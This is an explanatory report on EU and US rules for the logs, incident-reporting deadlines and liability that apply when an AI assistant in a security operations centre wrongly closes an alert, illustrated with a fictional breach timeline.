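Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under Articles 19 and 26, the provider (the company that supplies the system) and the deployer (the organization that uses it) must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. For systems that identify people remotely by face or gait, the Act lists the minimum the logs must contain, including who verified each match. It doesn't list minimum contents for other high-risk systems, so a high-risk assistant's logs could comply without including everything an investigator would want.

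These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) postponed them without changing the logging articles. They now start on December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as critical infrastructure and employment, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws (Annex I). Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

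Alert triage comes closest to Annex III's entry for safety components in critical infrastructure, which includes electricity, water and digital services. Recital 55, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, excludes components intended "solely for cybersecurity purposes". Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), a safety component must directly protect people or property from physical harm, and tools that help detect unauthorized access fall outside the category.

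The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page describes another example, which closely resembles alert triage. The system monitors an electricity grid's network traffic, identifies suspicious activity and alerts security staff. The Commission considers it outside the high-risk category, partly because it operates independently of the systems that control the grid.

An assistant that could disconnect a substation's control computers would not fit that example so well. The July 2026 amendment, which came after the draft guidelines, also states that AI systems whose failure would endanger health and safety count as safety components. Someone could argue that this includes an assistant that closes an alert about an intruder in a water treatment plant. The recital is a strong argument against that reading, but no court has tested it. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the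 classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

A security tool could also be high-risk for other reasons. According to Open Legal Blog Archive's *high risk ai system guidance published* (2026), the draft guidance treats cybersecurity AI as potentially in scope when it is part of a regulated product. That might affect security software inside a medical device, but probably not a SOC's assistant. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* explains that Annex III also covers systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance. A tool might qualify if it scores employees as insider threats or ranks analysts by their closures, but an assistant that investigates a suspicious login is unlikely to.

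The Act already requires providers and deployers of ordinary assistants to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, although the amended text doesn't require them to guarantee any particular level.

### How long must a SOC keep its logs?

The most detailed EU rules on security logs come from NIS2, a directive on cybersecurity in important sectors. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) applies NIS2 to managed security providers, cloud companies and several other digital businesses. They must assess suspicious events against criteria set in advance, review the relevant logs, and reassess an event when new information appears. They must also protect logs from unauthorized changes, include logs from security tools where appropriate, and synchronize their systems' clocks where feasible.

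The regulation also requires these companies to log their response to an incident and record evidence. If an assistant wrongly closes an alert, the company may never record an incident, so it is unclear whether this duty would cover the assistant's investigation, even though the records of such alerts might matter most. A cautious company would keep the assistant's trace as part of its assessment of the event.

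| Rule | Who must follow it | What they must keep | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Automatic logs under their control | At least six months |
| Implementing Regulation 2024/2690 | Managed security providers, cloud companies and other listed digital businesses in the EU | Security logs and evidence from incident response | A period that the company sets in advance |
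| US memorandum M-21-31, from August 2021 | Federal agencies | Most system and security logs | 12 months in searchable storage, then 18 months in cheaper storage |
| PCI DSS, an industry standard enforced by contract | Businesses that handle payment cards | Audit logs | 12 months, with the latest three months immediately available |

M-21-31 predates today's assistants, so its log categories were not designed for the traces these assistants produce. An agency could keep every firewall log for 30 months and still have no record of which ones the assistant searched.

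The shortest period in the table is too short for some intrusions. If a SOC deletes its traces after six months and discovers an intruder in the eighth month, it can't determine why it closed the first alert. But EU data protection law forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary, so a SOC that keeps traces for two years needs a documented reason.

### What are the deadlines for reporting an incident?

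NIS2 requires an organization to send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. For the companies covered by the 2024 regulation, an incident is significant if it could cost them more than €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower. Malicious access that could severely disrupt operations also counts.

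Banks and other financial firms in the EU follow DORA, a separate law on digital resilience. They must send an initial notification within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and normally within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. An intermediate report is due 72 hours after that notification, and a final report a month after the intermediate one. The classification rules, in a copy on Eurlexa, are meant to cover intrusions that may have serious consequences even if their impact isn't yet known, so a bank can't just wait to see whether an intruder does damage.

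In the US, a 2023 Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule gives listed companies four business days to disclose an incident after deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. They must make that decision without unreasonable delay after discovering the incident. Banking groups petitioned the SEC in May 2025 to repeal the disclosure requirement, so it may have changed since then.

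The timeline below follows a fictional cloud company that operates in the EU and is listed in the US. The two DORA rows show what would change if the company were a bank.

| Time in 2026 | Event or deadline | What the company needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, September 1, 09:00 | An alert reports an unusual administrator login | When the SOC first received a warning |
| September 1, 09:04 | The assistant closes the alert as harmless | What the assistant checked, and whether anyone reviewed the closure |
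| Thursday, September 17, 14:00 | A customer reports stolen data | Which earlier alerts involved the same account |
| September 17, 18:00 | Investigators link the theft to the login and conclude that the incident is significant | When the company became aware |
| September 17, 20:00 | *DORA:* the bank classifies the incident as major | Which criteria the incident met |
| September 17, midnight | *DORA:* initial notification due | When the bank detected and classified the incident |
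| Friday, September 18, 18:00 | *NIS2:* early warning due | Whether the incident looks malicious or could affect other countries |
| Sunday, September 20, 18:00 | *NIS2:* notification due | How severe the incident is, and any known indicators |
| Friday, September 25 | *SEC:* disclosure due, if the company decided on September 21 that the incident was material | The incident's nature, scope, timing and impact |
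| Tuesday, October 20 | *NIS2:* final report due, if the company sent its notification on September 20 | The likely root cause |

The company must send its early warning within 24 hours, but the relevant alert is 16 days old. If the SOC kept only a note reading "benign, closed", its investigators would spend part of those 24 hours repeating searches, and some might no longer return the same results.

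#### Does the clock start when the alert fires?

Under the 2024 regulation, a company becomes aware of a significant incident when, after an initial assessment, it has "a reasonable degree of certainty" that one has occurred, so the clock in the example probably started on September 17. The regulation also requires companies to assess suspicious events in a timely manner. An authority could therefore still ask whether four minutes of automated searching on September 1 was an adequate assessment, and the trace would be the company's best evidence on both points.

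The case would be harder if the assistant had correctly called the alert malicious on September 1 but nobody had opened its report until September 17. The regulation doesn't specify whether a verdict from software can make a company aware. A company could argue that awareness requires a person, but an authority could reply that the company chose to have software do the initial assessment. A SOC can reduce this risk by setting a time limit for a person to open each escalated alert and recording when someone first does.

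An early alert can also change what a company has to report. If a service goes down and nobody can determine when the disruption began, under the regulation its duration runs from when the company detected the incident or when the incident first appeared in the logs, whichever is earlier. Companies must also check every quarter for repeated incidents with the same apparent cause. Two smaller ones within six months can together count as significant if their combined cost is high enough. A SOC that wrongly closed the alert for the first incident could miss the connection.

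The EU may soon simplify how companies submit these reports. The law firm Alston & Bird describes a proposed online portal for incidents under NIS2, DORA and other EU laws. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* says the proposal would keep NIS2's staged deadlines. EU governments agreed their negotiating position on October 21, 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The next day, White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that negotiations with the other EU institutions were still ahead. The current reporting channels therefore still apply.

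### What do official agencies advise?

Guidance from the US standards agency NIST and national cybersecurity agencies is mostly voluntary for private companies, though a contract or regulator can make it binding. The guidance can also influence what a court or regulator considers reasonable care.

NIST's incident response guide, SP 800-61 Revision 3 (April 2025), recommends recording the actions taken during an investigation and preserving the integrity of those records. The advice applies whether a person or an assistant took the action, so it fits AI triage well. In December 2025, NIST published a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile, which covers both the use of AI in cyber defense and the security of AI systems.

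In May 2025 the Australian and US cybersecurity agencies and their partners published guidance on SIEMs and on SOAR platforms, which automate responses to alerts. They advise organizations to get accurate alerts from the SIEM before automating responses, and not to treat automation as a replacement for human responders. The guidance mainly covers automation with prewritten playbooks, but the advice is at least as relevant to an assistant that can choose its own searches.

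The UK's National Cyber Security Centre gave the most specific advice on records in a December 2025 article about prompt injection. It suggests logging a model's full inputs and outputs, along with its tool calls. The advice is meant to help defenders detect attacks on the model, but a SOC that followed it would also have most of the records it needs to reconstruct how an alert was closed.

### Who answers for a wrong closure?

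No published court ruling or regulator's decision appears to concern an alert that an AI system closed. Cases about ignored alerts, outsourced security work and faulty software give some indication of how such a case might be decided.

#### The organization that was attacked

The organization that owns the systems usually answers to regulators first, whoever or whatever closed the alert. NIS2 requires senior management to approve and oversee cybersecurity measures, and managers can be liable if the organization breaks those rules. Its largest fines must have a maximum of at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Under DORA, a bank that outsources technology services remains fully responsible for complying with the law.

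In October 2025 the UK Information Commissioner's Office fined the outsourcing company Capita £14 million over a 2023 breach that exposed the data of 6.6 million people. A security tool had raised a high-priority alert within ten minutes, but Capita, which aimed to respond within an hour, took 58 hours to isolate the device. The regulator also found that its SOC was understaffed. An organization that let an assistant close alerts without measuring how many attacks the assistant missed could face similar criticism, because it too would have had a warning and no adequate process for acting on it.

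An organization is unlikely to escape responsibility for a wrong closure by blaming the software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own wrong advice to a passenger. The ruling concerned a small consumer claim and doesn't bind other courts, but a SOC that configured its assistant itself would have even less reason to expect the argument to succeed.

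#### The managed provider

A managed security provider may be liable to its customer under their contract, and in the EU it also has its own duties under NIS2. A regulator can also penalize a service provider directly. Capita's fine included £6 million for a subsidiary that handled data on behalf of pension schemes.

A provider's responsibility for a wrong closure depends largely on what it agreed to do. In July 2025 Clorox sued the IT company Cognizant for $380 million, alleging that Cognizant's help desk gave a hacker passwords without checking the caller's identity. Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it for a narrow set of help desk services, not to manage its cybersecurity. A similar dispute could follow a wrong closure if the provider promised "24-hour monitoring" but the contract didn't specify whether a person had to review each alert. The contract should state who may switch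 on automatic closing, how soon the provider must report a mistake, and whether the customer can get the complete record.

#### The vendor

A customer may find it difficult to recover losses from the company that sells the assistant. Security vendors' contracts commonly cap damages and state that the product won't find every threat, a disclaimer that CrowdStrike's standard terms have included. The customer would probably need to show something more serious than a single wrong verdict, such as a false claim about accuracy or a defect that the vendor knew about and ignored.

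Such contract terms don't always stop a lawsuit. After a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed millions of computers in July 2024, Delta Air Lines sued for losses of about $500 million. CrowdStrike argued that its contract limited any liability to a much smaller sum, but in May 2025 a judge in Georgia allowed Delta to pursue a claim of gross negligence. The update caused immediate and visible damage. A customer would find it harder to prove that an assistant's wrong closure caused a loss, because they would have to show that an analyst would have recognized the attack and stopped it in time.

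The EU's new product liability directive treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Only individuals can claim under it, for harm such as injury or the loss of personal files, so a company can't use it to recover the cost of a breach.

#### The analyst

An analyst who carelessly closes an alert could face discipline at work but is unlikely to have to pay for the breach personally. The best-known US cases against individuals involved senior security staff accused of misleading others rather than misjudging an alert. In 2022, a jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of concealing a breach, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 2025. The SEC sued the security chief of SolarWinds over statements to investors, but a judge dismissed most of the case in 2024 and the SEC dropped the rest in November 2025.

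An analyst named in the record can still be blamed for failures that weren't theirs. A recorded one-click approval doesn't show that a manager expected 200 approvals in a shift or that the assistant omitted a failed search. To assign blame fairly, investigators would also need the SOC's staffing levels, its review policy and the name of the person who switched on automatic closing.
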